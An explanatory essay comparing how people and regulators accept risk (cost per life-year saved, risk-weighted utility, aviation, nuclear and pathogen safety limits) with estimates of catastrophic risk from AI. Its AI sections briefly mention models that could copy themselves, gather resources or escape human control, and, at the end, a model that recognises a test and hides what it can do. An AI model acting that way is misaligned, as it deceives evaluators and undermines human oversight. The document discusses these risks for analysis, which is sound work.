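Tammy Tengs and John Graham followed this in 1996 with a study of what the pattern cost in lives. They used the 185 interventions for which they had national figures, and asked experts how far each one was in use. Tengs described the work in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report published by the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), an American think tank. The 185 interventions cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money, spent on the most cost-effective of them, would have saved 1,230,000. In lives, Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and been $31.1 billion a year better off. (That is more than the original spending, presumably because some of the interventions that would have expanded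 pay for themselves.)

One of Tengs's comparisons shows where such gains come from. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have reached the remaining babies and saved 192 years of life, at a loss of about three days of life from the plant controls.

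Tengs also tested simpler rules on a set of ten interventions with a budget of about $210 million. Actual spending saved 7,645 years of life. Ranking programmes by cost per year of life saved would have saved the most, 9,325. Starting with the programmes that affect the most people would have saved 8,999, within 4% of that. Starting with the cheapest would have saved 8,367, and starting with those that save the most life-years would have saved 8,357.

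Results like these make the existing differences between safety standards hard to defend. If nobody would choose to save three days of life instead of 192 years, then a government that does so has probably not compared the two. In the NCPA report, Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective an intervention was and how widely Americans used it. She found the same among 139 proposed government regulations, where better choices would have raised the life-years saved from 94,000 to 211,000 at the same cost.

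### The dispute over the figures

Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and politicians and other scholars widely repeated the figure of 60,000 lives. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that the data could not support the figure. She checked the 90 environmental measures that made up almost half of the 1996 study and found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into force. Tengs had said that the study assumed no implementation for just 20 of its 185 interventions. On those numbers, Tengs and Graham must have treated at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect as at least partly in use, so their reallocation would have included money that nobody was spending.

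Tengs answered that some measures might be in use without any regulation, according to experts she and her colleagues had interviewed. Heinzerling thought firms were very unlikely to adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. She also found the same measure listed several times with different costs. For example, two estimates for arsenic controls at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved.

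Heinzerling also objected to how Tengs and Graham had measured benefits. Their measure left out illnesses that don't kill and damage to ecosystems, which much of environmental law exists to prevent. It also reduced future benefits by 5% a year, so that a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Cancer mostly occurs late in life and long after exposure, and preventing it was usually the only benefit of toxin controls that anyone had quantified, so discounting made those controls look like especially poor value. At the same rate, she noted, the deaths of a billion people in 500 years would matter less than one death today. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that without it, we would always do better to bank the money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replied that saving lives will probably cost more later, and that many deaths can only be prevented now.

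The figure of 60,000 lives is therefore unreliable, but the argument for moving money does not depend on it. Over half of the possible gain lay in medicine and only about 5% in toxin control, and a case like the sickle cell screening can be made without estimating the national total. Heinzerling's criticism shows that the argument is demanding in practice, because it requires money that someone is actually spending and can move, and a measure of benefit that leaves out nothing important. Tengs and Graham took money only from programmes that save lives, and never asked, as Heinzerling did, whether some should come from farm subsidies or a new bomber.

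For AI, this argument applies to people who divide a budget, such as a government that pays for both pandemic preparedness and research on AI safety. If another million dollars would clearly save more lives in one than in the other, the government has a reason to shift money there. To know this, it would have to estimate how many lives a million dollars of AI safety research saves, and researchers disagree widely even about the size of the danger. The argument also can't connect the flight to AI as the plane argument requires, because refusing to fly doesn't free any money for making AI safer.

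### Caution about gambles as a whole

Moving money to save the most lives on average makes sense if averages are all that matter. Many people's choices suggest that they care about more than that. The best-known example is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second pair. In expected utility theory, whatever two options share has no effect on which is better, so nobody can maximise expected utility while making both choices.

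Buchak thinks that people who choose this way can be rational. According to the review of her book, she objects that expected utility theory treats each possible prize as adding the same value to a gamble whatever else might happen. A cautious person may also care about the gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is and how likely she is to do better than that.

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, introduces her formula by writing expected utility as a staircase. Start with the utility of the worst outcome. Then, for each step up to a better outcome, add the height of the step multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak's theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, changes one thing. It puts each of those probabilities through a function r, which stands for the person's attitude to risk:

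REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on. The probability of getting u₂ or better is p₂. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r makes probabilities smaller, for instance by squaring them, so that a one-half chance of getting u₂ or better counts as only a quarter.

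When there are only two outcomes, she should accept a risk if r(1 − p) is greater than L/(G + L). If she squares probabilities, her limit for the weekend flight falls from one in ten million to about one in twenty million, and her limit for the operation falls from 94% to 75%. For a person whose loss is nine times her gain, the limit falls from 10% to about 5%. This caution affects the limits far less than the stakes do, since the limits for the flight and the operation still differ by a factor of about fifteen million.

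The woman also got 75% when she valued years by their square root, so her choice about the operation can't show whether she gives less value to later years or less weight to the chance of a good result. Other choices can distinguish the two explanations, since valuing later years less has no bearing on whether she takes a bet for money. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds an attitude to risk to the utilities and degrees of belief in expected utility theory. All three have to stay steady, so her theory doesn't justify squaring probabilities when thinking about AI and taking them at face value when thinking about pandemics. Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is always rational, as Ahmed notes, and denies only that it is the only rational way to choose.

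One objection to the theory is that it isn't a rival to expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) shows how to move the extra weights from the probabilities to the utilities. Suppose the operation has an even chance of success and the woman squares probabilities. Her result is the same as if she took the probabilities at face value but counted dying as one and a half times as bad and recovering as half as good. An expected utility theorist can then say that the outcomes are simply worth that much to her in this gamble. Buchak attributes this objection to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew and rejects it. Letting the value of outcomes change with the gamble also brings back the worry that any choice can be made to look consistent. Buchak also answers Rachael Briggs, who objected that people who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions.

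Another group of objections concerns how much of the future a person takes into account. Someone who wins $1 million in Allais's puzzle still faces other risks for the rest of their life, so the prize is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, found that when these later risks are included in one natural way, the model in Buchak's book becomes risk-seeking and no longer fits the choices it was meant to explain. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offered two answers, and Thoma (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, found technical and philosophical problems with both. Buchak also responded in the same replies to James Joyce's commentary on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

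Thoma's further criticism probably matters most for everyday risks. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that if rational people judge whole courses of action over time, Buchak's theory gives about the same advice as expected utility theory. For example, someone who takes the coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 10,000 times will almost certainly finish well ahead, with an average profit of $50,000, so even a very cautious r hardly affects the value of the whole series. If people may instead judge each bet separately or frame it as they please, Thoma says, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Pooling bets has little effect when one gamble's stakes dwarf all the others, so a person who expects AI to be such a gamble could still follow Buchak's theory there.

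Philosophers are still working on risk-weighted expected utility theory. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) starts from the observation that Buchak weights an outcome using both its own probability and the probability of a strictly better outcome. The theory offers a respectable but unsettled defense of a stricter limit for AI than expected utility gives.

### Spreading risk and avoiding large accidents

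A government deciding about risks to many people may care how the danger is shared as well as how many people die. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that a natural preference about sharing risk has a surprising consequence. Suppose two people face independent risks of death that add up to 100%. In one arrangement, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. In the other, each has a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and many people would find the even split fairer.

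Splitting a risk evenly between two people, so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying, gives a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two. If a planner prefers this to one certain death, and judges only by the number of deaths, then two deaths must be less than twice as bad to her as one. Keeney showed that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours a balanced sharing of risk must be what he calls risk-prone, meaning that it ranks a gamble above a certain number of deaths with the same average.

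Many people also think that one accident with 200 deaths is worse than 200 accidents with one death each, an attitude that Keeney calls aversion to catastrophes. This aversion makes each further death in an accident count for more, while a preference for balance makes it count for less, so a planner who judges only by the number of deaths can't have both preferences.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people whether they preferred the certain loss of one life, not yet identified, in a population of N people or an independent 1/N chance of death for each of the N people. A majority favoured avoiding catastrophes, at least for the kind of alternatives in the study.

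The preference for balance has an even stranger implication for extinction risk. Compare a 10% chance that everyone on Earth dies with the certain death of a tenth of humanity. The expected number of deaths is the same, but a planner with a risk-prone utility function over deaths has to prefer the 10% chance of extinction. Few people who want to share risks fairly would accept that, and they can avoid it by considering more than the number of deaths. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) included two kinds of fairness in the utility function alongside the number of deaths: the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk and the fairness of the deaths that result. A planner still can't combine every such principle, and Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, worked out the largest sets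 that are compatible.

A regulator who is averse to catastrophes can consistently set a stricter limit on a hazard that could kill everyone at once than on road traffic, even where the expected number of deaths is the same. By that reasoning, she would also have to be stricter about pandemics and nuclear war, in proportion to how many people each could kill in a single event.

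## How consistent people's risk-taking is across domains

Buchak's theory and expected utility theory both require people to keep the same values and attitude to risk from one decision to the next. People who accuse others of inconsistency often assume that most sensible people do this, so anyone who doesn't has made an unusual mistake. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by asking the same people about several kinds of risk or by observing their choices.

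### Students and five kinds of risk

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, built a questionnaire that separates five domains of risk: financial, such as co-signing a friend's car loan; health, such as driving home after three drinks; recreational, such as bungee jumping; ethical, such as cheating on an exam; and social, such as defending an unpopular opinion at a party. They tried 101 items on 560 undergraduates at Ohio State University, who rated how likely they were to do each thing and how risky it seemed. They then kept the ten items in each domain that best fitted the rest.

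A month later, 121 of the students returned and also rated the benefits they would expect. Weber and colleagues classified a student as risk-averse in a domain if the student scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and as risk-seeking if the student scored more than one above. Of the 116 students they classified, none was risk-averse in all five domains and only four were risk-seeking in all five. Weber and colleagues concluded that the risks a person is willing to take depend on the domain.

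Their table also suggests that the variation was usually modest. Forty-one students were in the middle band in every domain. Only two were risk-averse in some domains and risk-seeking in others, compared with the 33 or so expected if a student's place in one domain were unrelated to her place in the rest. The number is low partly because Weber and colleagues chose the returning students to give a spread from very cautious to very bold overall.

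In a further study of 357 students, health and ethical risk-taking correlated at 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but health risk-taking and investing correlated at only 0.04. Even investing and gambling, which both put money at risk, correlated at only 0.33. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, later shortened the questionnaire for wider use and found that willingness to take risks varied about seven times as much among one person's answers as between people.

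Weber and colleagues also asked why the same student was bold in one domain and careful in another. They fitted a simple formula to each student's ratings:

willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The number b measures how strongly a student dislikes risk as she perceives it. Across all 50 items, it was clearly negative, meaning averse to risk, for 107 of the 116 students. Students who said they would do dangerous things mostly thought those things weren't very dangerous, or expected large benefits from them. A woman who would bungee jump but won't buy shares may therefore have the same attitude to risk in both cases and think the jump is fairly safe.

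This defence only goes so far. Nearly everyone disliked perceived risk, but by different amounts in different domains. On average, it reduced willingness almost three times as much for money as for health, and students who disliked it strongly in one domain were not especially likely to do so in another. The ratings of risk and benefit weren't independent either. Students who expected more benefit from an activity also tended to see less risk in it, with an average correlation of −0.46, although in most real choices bigger risks come with bigger rewards. If liking an activity makes it look safer, a person's beliefs can explain her choices without justifying them. (Dread also affects how risky a hazard seems.)

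### Insurance and pensions

Insurance is a stricter test, because people pay for their choices and every outcome is an amount of money. Under expected utility theory, losing $500 should be equally bad for a household whether the roof or the car caused the loss.

Many insurance policies have a deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a household has a 5% chance of a home insurance claim this year and can pay $60 more to cut its deductible by $500. The lower deductible saves $25 on average, so a household that buys it gives up $35 on average to reduce its risk. Economists can use such choices to estimate how risk-averse the household is, then check whether its car insurance choices imply the same level.

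Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, studied households that had both home and car insurance and found that many were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. But the calculation assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim, so a family that overestimates its chance of a burglary would look more risk-averse about its home than it is.

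*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) used a looser test on more kinds of choice. It covered 12,752 American employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Most of their choices were recent, because Alcoa had introduced new benefits in 2004. Each employee chose a level of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest pension contributions. Two-thirds took the most generous drug cover, and two-fifths put none of their pension contributions into the two safest funds, so at least 7% did both. That combination may be sensible for a worker who won't touch the pension for 20 years.

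Einav and colleagues found that employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one choice were somewhat more likely to do so in the others. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed personal characteristics did. The pension decision was much less closely related to the insurance choices, though the link was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially experienced employees.

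They then estimated that just over 30% of employees could have made all six choices with a single level of risk aversion. The test was generous because it allowed employees to be more cautious about, say, dental bills than pensions, provided that the difference was the same for everyone.

Differences in stakes may partly explain why people's risk-taking is inconsistent across domains. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' choices in five types of insurance cover: three with deductibles for property damage, and two with limits on how much the insurer would pay if the household were liable to someone else. Households that were more cautious than others in one choice tended to be more cautious in choices with similar stakes, but not in choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to account for this.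 A household can therefore have stable preferences and still care less than its neighbour about losing $500 but more about losing $500,000.

This result is a problem for the plane argument, which goes from the death of one passenger to the death of everyone. If a household's choice of deductible is a poor predictor of its choice of liability cover, a refusal to fly is probably a poor predictor of how someone would weigh a risk of extinction.

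### Whether people have a general attitude to risk

Six choices by employees of one company are too narrow a sample to settle whether people have a general attitude to risk. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, who completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Some measures were questionnaires about attitudes, others counted real activities such as smoking and gambling, and the rest came from eight behavioural tasks, most with real money at stake. In one task, a player inflates a picture of a balloon and earns more with each pump, but loses the money if it bursts.

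The average correlation among the behavioural measures was only 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the questionnaires. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants from boldest to most cautious on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks, the result looked almost the same as if the rankings had been random.

The questionnaires and the counts of real activities did have something in common, which Frey and colleagues captured in a statistical model with one general factor for willingness to take risks and seven narrower ones, for instance for health, investment and traffic. The model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was almost unrelated to the behavioural tasks, but it was very stable over time. When 109 people repeated the tests six months later, their scores on it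 correlated with their earlier ones at 0.85, compared with an average of 0.46 for the behavioural measures.

Later work has mostly confirmed the weakness of behavioural tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* combined long-running data on 358 measures and again found behavioural measures much less stable over time than self-reports. The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found in two large data sets that people with better memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but on average took no more risks in behavioural tasks.

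Schneider and Sutter (2026) report more encouraging results in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*. They tested 658 adolescents for prudence and temperance, two attitudes that most tasks ignore. Prudent people, in the economists' sense, would rather face an unavoidable gamble when they are rich than when they are poor. Temperate people prefer an even chance of facing one gamble or another to an even chance of facing both or neither. These attitudes were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive behaviour and handling of money. Tasks may therefore disagree partly because they measure too little. A temperate person can also consistently refuse a new risk because she already bears others, even if she would accept it on its own.

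### Why one person's choices differ

A person can look bold in one study and cautious in another for any of four reasons, only one of which is clearly a fault in that person.

| Why her choices differ | Evidence | Is she inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks one hazard is less dangerous or more worthwhile | Ratings by Weber and colleagues' students | Not if she can defend her estimates |
| One choice has far larger stakes | The 2018 comparison of five types of insurance cover | Not on that ground alone |
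| The measure is noisy | Frey and colleagues' repeated tests | No |
| Her attitude to risk changes between choices | The 2011 comparison of home and car insurance, if households know their chances of a claim | Yes |

None of the studies can separate all four. Weber and colleagues recorded beliefs but relied on what students said they would do. The insurance records show real decisions but not what the buyers believed. Frey and colleagues estimated noise from people who took the tests twice, and a gap between tasks and questionnaires remained after they allowed for it. They also suspect that the prizes in such tasks may be too small to show how people treat serious risks.

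### Whether incoherence is costly

Inconsistency could be common and still be a mistake worth correcting. The traditional reason to correct it is that it costs money. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Later theorists applied the idea to preferences. If a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap he likes, a trader can charge him three cents to end up with the fruit he started with, then do it again.

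Inconsistent insurance choices can lose a household money even if no trader exploits them. Suppose the household that paid $60 to cut its home deductible refuses to pay $40 for the same cut on its car, where the chance of a claim is also 5%. It still has a 5% chance of an extra $500 bill. The opposite choices would have left it with the same risk for $40, so it has wasted $20. Spending a safety budget on the less efficient programme is the same mistake on a larger scale.

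Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (who also worked on the Basel and Berlin study) doubted that such losses matter much in practice. Their review, *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), found little evidence that breaking the rules of coherent choice leaves people poorer, less healthy or less happy. Few people ever meet the fruit trader, and someone who did would probably notice the losses after one or two rounds of trading.

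Their review is a good response to the claim that incoherence is ruinous in itself, but it is less convincing about costs that nobody notices. Nothing shows the household that it wasted $20, so it has no chance to learn from the mistake, and a researcher would find the loss only by comparing the two policies.

Learning from losses would also fail where a loss is final. Suppose each of 20 new AI systems adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and a woman accepts each one for its benefits. Together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. If she would have refused all 20 as a package with the same benefits and total risk, she has ended up with a combination she didn't want, and no small loss along the way would have warned her. The LessWrong post against gambling with extinction raises a similar concern.

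However, the sure-loss argument does not apply to most comparisons between AI and other hazards, because nobody can swap a safer flight for a safer AI system. The argument for moving money did not apply to them for the same reason.

### Accusing one side

Suppose a critic calls a researcher who campaigns for a pause in AI development a hypocrite because she rides a motorcycle. Her choices are not surprising, since recreational and health risk-taking correlated at only 0.34 in Weber and colleagues' last study. The critic could as easily have found an AI executive who insists on the best health insurance and keeps his whole pension in shares. If different levels of caution in different parts of life count as hypocrisy, most of Alcoa's workforce are hypocrites too.

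Nearly everyone is inconsistent about which risks they accept, so inconsistency alone can't show that one side of the AI dispute reasons worse than the other. That would take evidence that one side is less consistent, and none of these studies sorted people by their views on AI.

An inconsistency is still a mistake if it is common, but a critic has to check that someone's choices are inconsistent before faulting them. The critic can check by asking, as Weber and colleagues asked their students, how dangerous each activity seems and what the person expects to gain from it. If the campaigner puts her chance of dying on the motorcycle at one in 1,000 a year and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, her choices are easily consistent, so the critic's disagreement is with her 10% estimate.

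## Safety limits in aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research compared with AI

Regulators also have to be consistent in the risks they accept, and they decide for other people and publish their limits. Comparing those limits with the risk from AI requires converting them to a common unit, because aviation regulators express risk per flight-hour, nuclear regulators per year, and critics of pathogen research per laboratory.

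### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on airliner failures that would have worse effects. Its circular for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload about once in 1,000 flight-hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a failure that might injure passengers, and once in 10 million for one that might seriously injure or kill someone. For a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion hours.

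The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the last figure to a target for all of an aircraft's systems together of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours. A two-hour flight on an aircraft that just met the overall target would have a one in 5 million chance of a fatal system failure. IATA counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather, so aircraft systems probably do better than the target.

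Meeting the numerical limit is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, aircraft manufacturers must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient evidence that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. For emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment, it has not found a way to calculate probabilities because evacuations differ so much, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

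### Nuclear power

The British scheme comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear plants at the time. In this document, tolerating a risk means living with it for certain benefits, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE refuses a risk that is too great, and asks for no further precautions against one that is small enough. Between these two levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, this means reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

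*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The paper states these limits per plant-year, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major accidents, treats such limits as a person's risk of death per year. By HSE's account, traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, or roughly one in 11,000, so the upper limit was close to the existing risk on the roads. The lower limit matched HSE's figure for dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, though it had warned that not every industry would have the same limits.

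The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its safety goals to the risks that people already face. Reactor accidents should not add more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident, and running the plant should not add more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. The NRC puts accidental deaths at about five per 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal limits the added risk to roughly one in 2 million a year. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

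Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that many use the same limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. If so, regulators with the same limit may not have chosen it independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the limit is right.

### Accidents that could kill many people

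Someone who lives beside a chemical plant faces the same personal risk whether an accident would kill only them or the whole town. Regulators therefore often set a second limit, called a societal risk threshold, on the chance of a single accident that kills many people. If the limit becomes ten times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths, the expected number of deaths stays the same. A regulator who is averse to catastrophes, in Keeney's sense, would tighten it faster than that. The FAA's limit stops tightening at two deaths, so it is the same for a small airliner as for one with 500 people aboard.

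These limits vary far more than the individual ones. Koessler and colleagues report that for accidents with 1,000 deaths, acceptable risks range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. In Britain, the Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set that threshold at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, 100,000 times stricter.

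Some of the difference may come from how much each limit covers, since an accident somewhere on a transport network is more likely than one in a particular tunnel. For example, US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is about three times higher than each of the old ones, but the total risk allowed hardly changed.

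### Research on dangerous pathogens

Governments have mostly controlled research on dangerous pathogens through containment rules and project reviews, without a numerical limit on the chance of a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) tried to estimate that chance in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used records of past laboratory infections to assess research that makes influenza viruses spread more easily. They estimated that each year of such work at one laboratory carries about a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, which amounts to an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

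Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose team does this kind of research, replied in 2015 that they had ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. By his calculation, a pandemic would start there less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 33 million, largely because the two sides disagree about how much those precautions reduce the risk.

Hansson's point that the experts may be mistaken is a serious problem for Fouchier's figure. If there is one chance in 10,000 that he has overlooked something and that Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, the yearly chance of a pandemic is about one in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby could also be wrong, since few of the infections in their records involved viruses like these. But if even their lower figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is right, society holds this research to a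 much looser standard than dangerous freight. That figure is 20,000 times the 0.1 expected deaths a year that the British transport limit allows from accidents that kill 1,000 people.

### AI in the same units

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within the next decade is easier to convert to an annual risk than most because he gave a period. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. The table compares this with the other limits as one person's risk of death per year, assuming that an airline passenger flies ten hours a year.

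| Limit or estimate | As stated | One person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, each catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 100 million |
| Aircraft, all systems together | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | 1 in a million |
| US nuclear safety goal for accidents | 0.1% of existing accident risk | about 1 in 2 million |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million |
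| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI, on Hubinger's estimate | over 10% in ten years | about 1 in 100 |

By his estimate, AI's risk to each person is about 100 times the UK's upper limit and 10,000 times the level the UK would broadly accept.

Comparing the raw figures would give a far larger gap. Ten percent is 100 million times one in a billion, but the ten percent covers a decade, while the one in a billion covers one hour and one kind of failure. A decade has about 88,000 hours, so Hubinger's estimate comes to 1.2 in a million per hour, only about 12 times the target for all of an aircraft's systems. Someone who flew nonstop for ten years on an aircraft that only just met that target would have a little under a 1% chance of dying in a system failure.

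AI Impacts set no time limit in the broadest version of its question, so nobody can convert the answers into yearly rates. If a researcher meant 10% over a century, the yearly figure would be about 0.1%, still ten times the UK's upper limit. The danger may also be concentrated in the few years when companies first build systems that could escape human control. An average would then understate the risk in those years and overstate it in the rest.

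Individual limits also don't account for extinction killing everyone at once. If the British transport limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths kept tightening in proportion to the death toll, the unacceptable level for 8 billion deaths would be about one in 80 billion a year. The 1% figure is 800 million times higher. This is an extrapolation, since no regulator wrote the transport limit with extinction in mind, but it shows how much the comparison depends on whether one starts from the individual or the societal limit.

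### Risks accepted one release at a time

A limit on the risk from each release can permit a very large total risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set his at 2% for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If OpenAI's chief executive could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could presumably accept the same risk for GPT-6, and other companies could do likewise for their models. After a few dozen releases, Häggström writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

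If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so the total risk is about 51%. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

Independence between releases is a strong assumption. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about whether a certain kind of AI system is dangerous at all. If the first release would reveal the danger and nothing goes wrong, later releases of the same kind add little risk, and the total stays close to 2%. Häggström's sum applies better when each model is more capable than the last, because an earlier model's safety is then weaker evidence that the next one is safe. Aviation regulators avoid much of this problem by counting risk per flight-hour, because the total for a fleet can then be calculated from the hours it flies.

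### Earlier decisions that risked everyone

Scientists had to consider a risk of ending the world at least twice before the current debate about AI. Häggström recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it probably wouldn't. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. The report dates from 1946, so it is not precise evidence of the doubts the people in charge had on the day of the test. Häggström sees the same pattern in 2023, when OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released it.

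Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. They had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and they also used astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays, to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group put the chance of catastrophe below one in 50 million, which some commentators found reassuring enough by itself.

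The physicist Adrian Kent (2004) disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With 6 billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone means up to 120 expected deaths, and another group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Kent calculated that to match how governments limit radiation, the chance of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a quadrillion a year (1 in 10¹⁵), even without counting future generations. On Hubinger's estimate, the risk from AI is ten trillion times higher than that.

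Kent, though, was criticising an upper bound. The real chance of a killer strangelet could have been zero, as the theory implied, whereas Hubinger's 10% is his estimate of the chance itself. Häggström is also wary of multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. He calculates that a one in a million chance of an AI model killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks that deserves very serious weight, but he would not call the risk forbidden on that ground alone. His doubt matters much less at 10%, which isn't a tiny probability.

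### What AI developers use instead

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Under the pledge, they could define these thresholds by what a model can do, and most did. These capability thresholds are levels of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

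In an April 2026 review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that companies apply such thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing one can lead the company to withhold a model or stop developing it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks tied thresholds to specific safeguards and security measures.

A capability threshold leaves out how likely the harm is. Two equally capable models differ in risk if one is open to everyone and the other only to a few vetted scientists. Koessler and colleagues point out that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Häggström worries that thresholds could instead be too lenient, because companies measure abilities by testing, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it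 can do.

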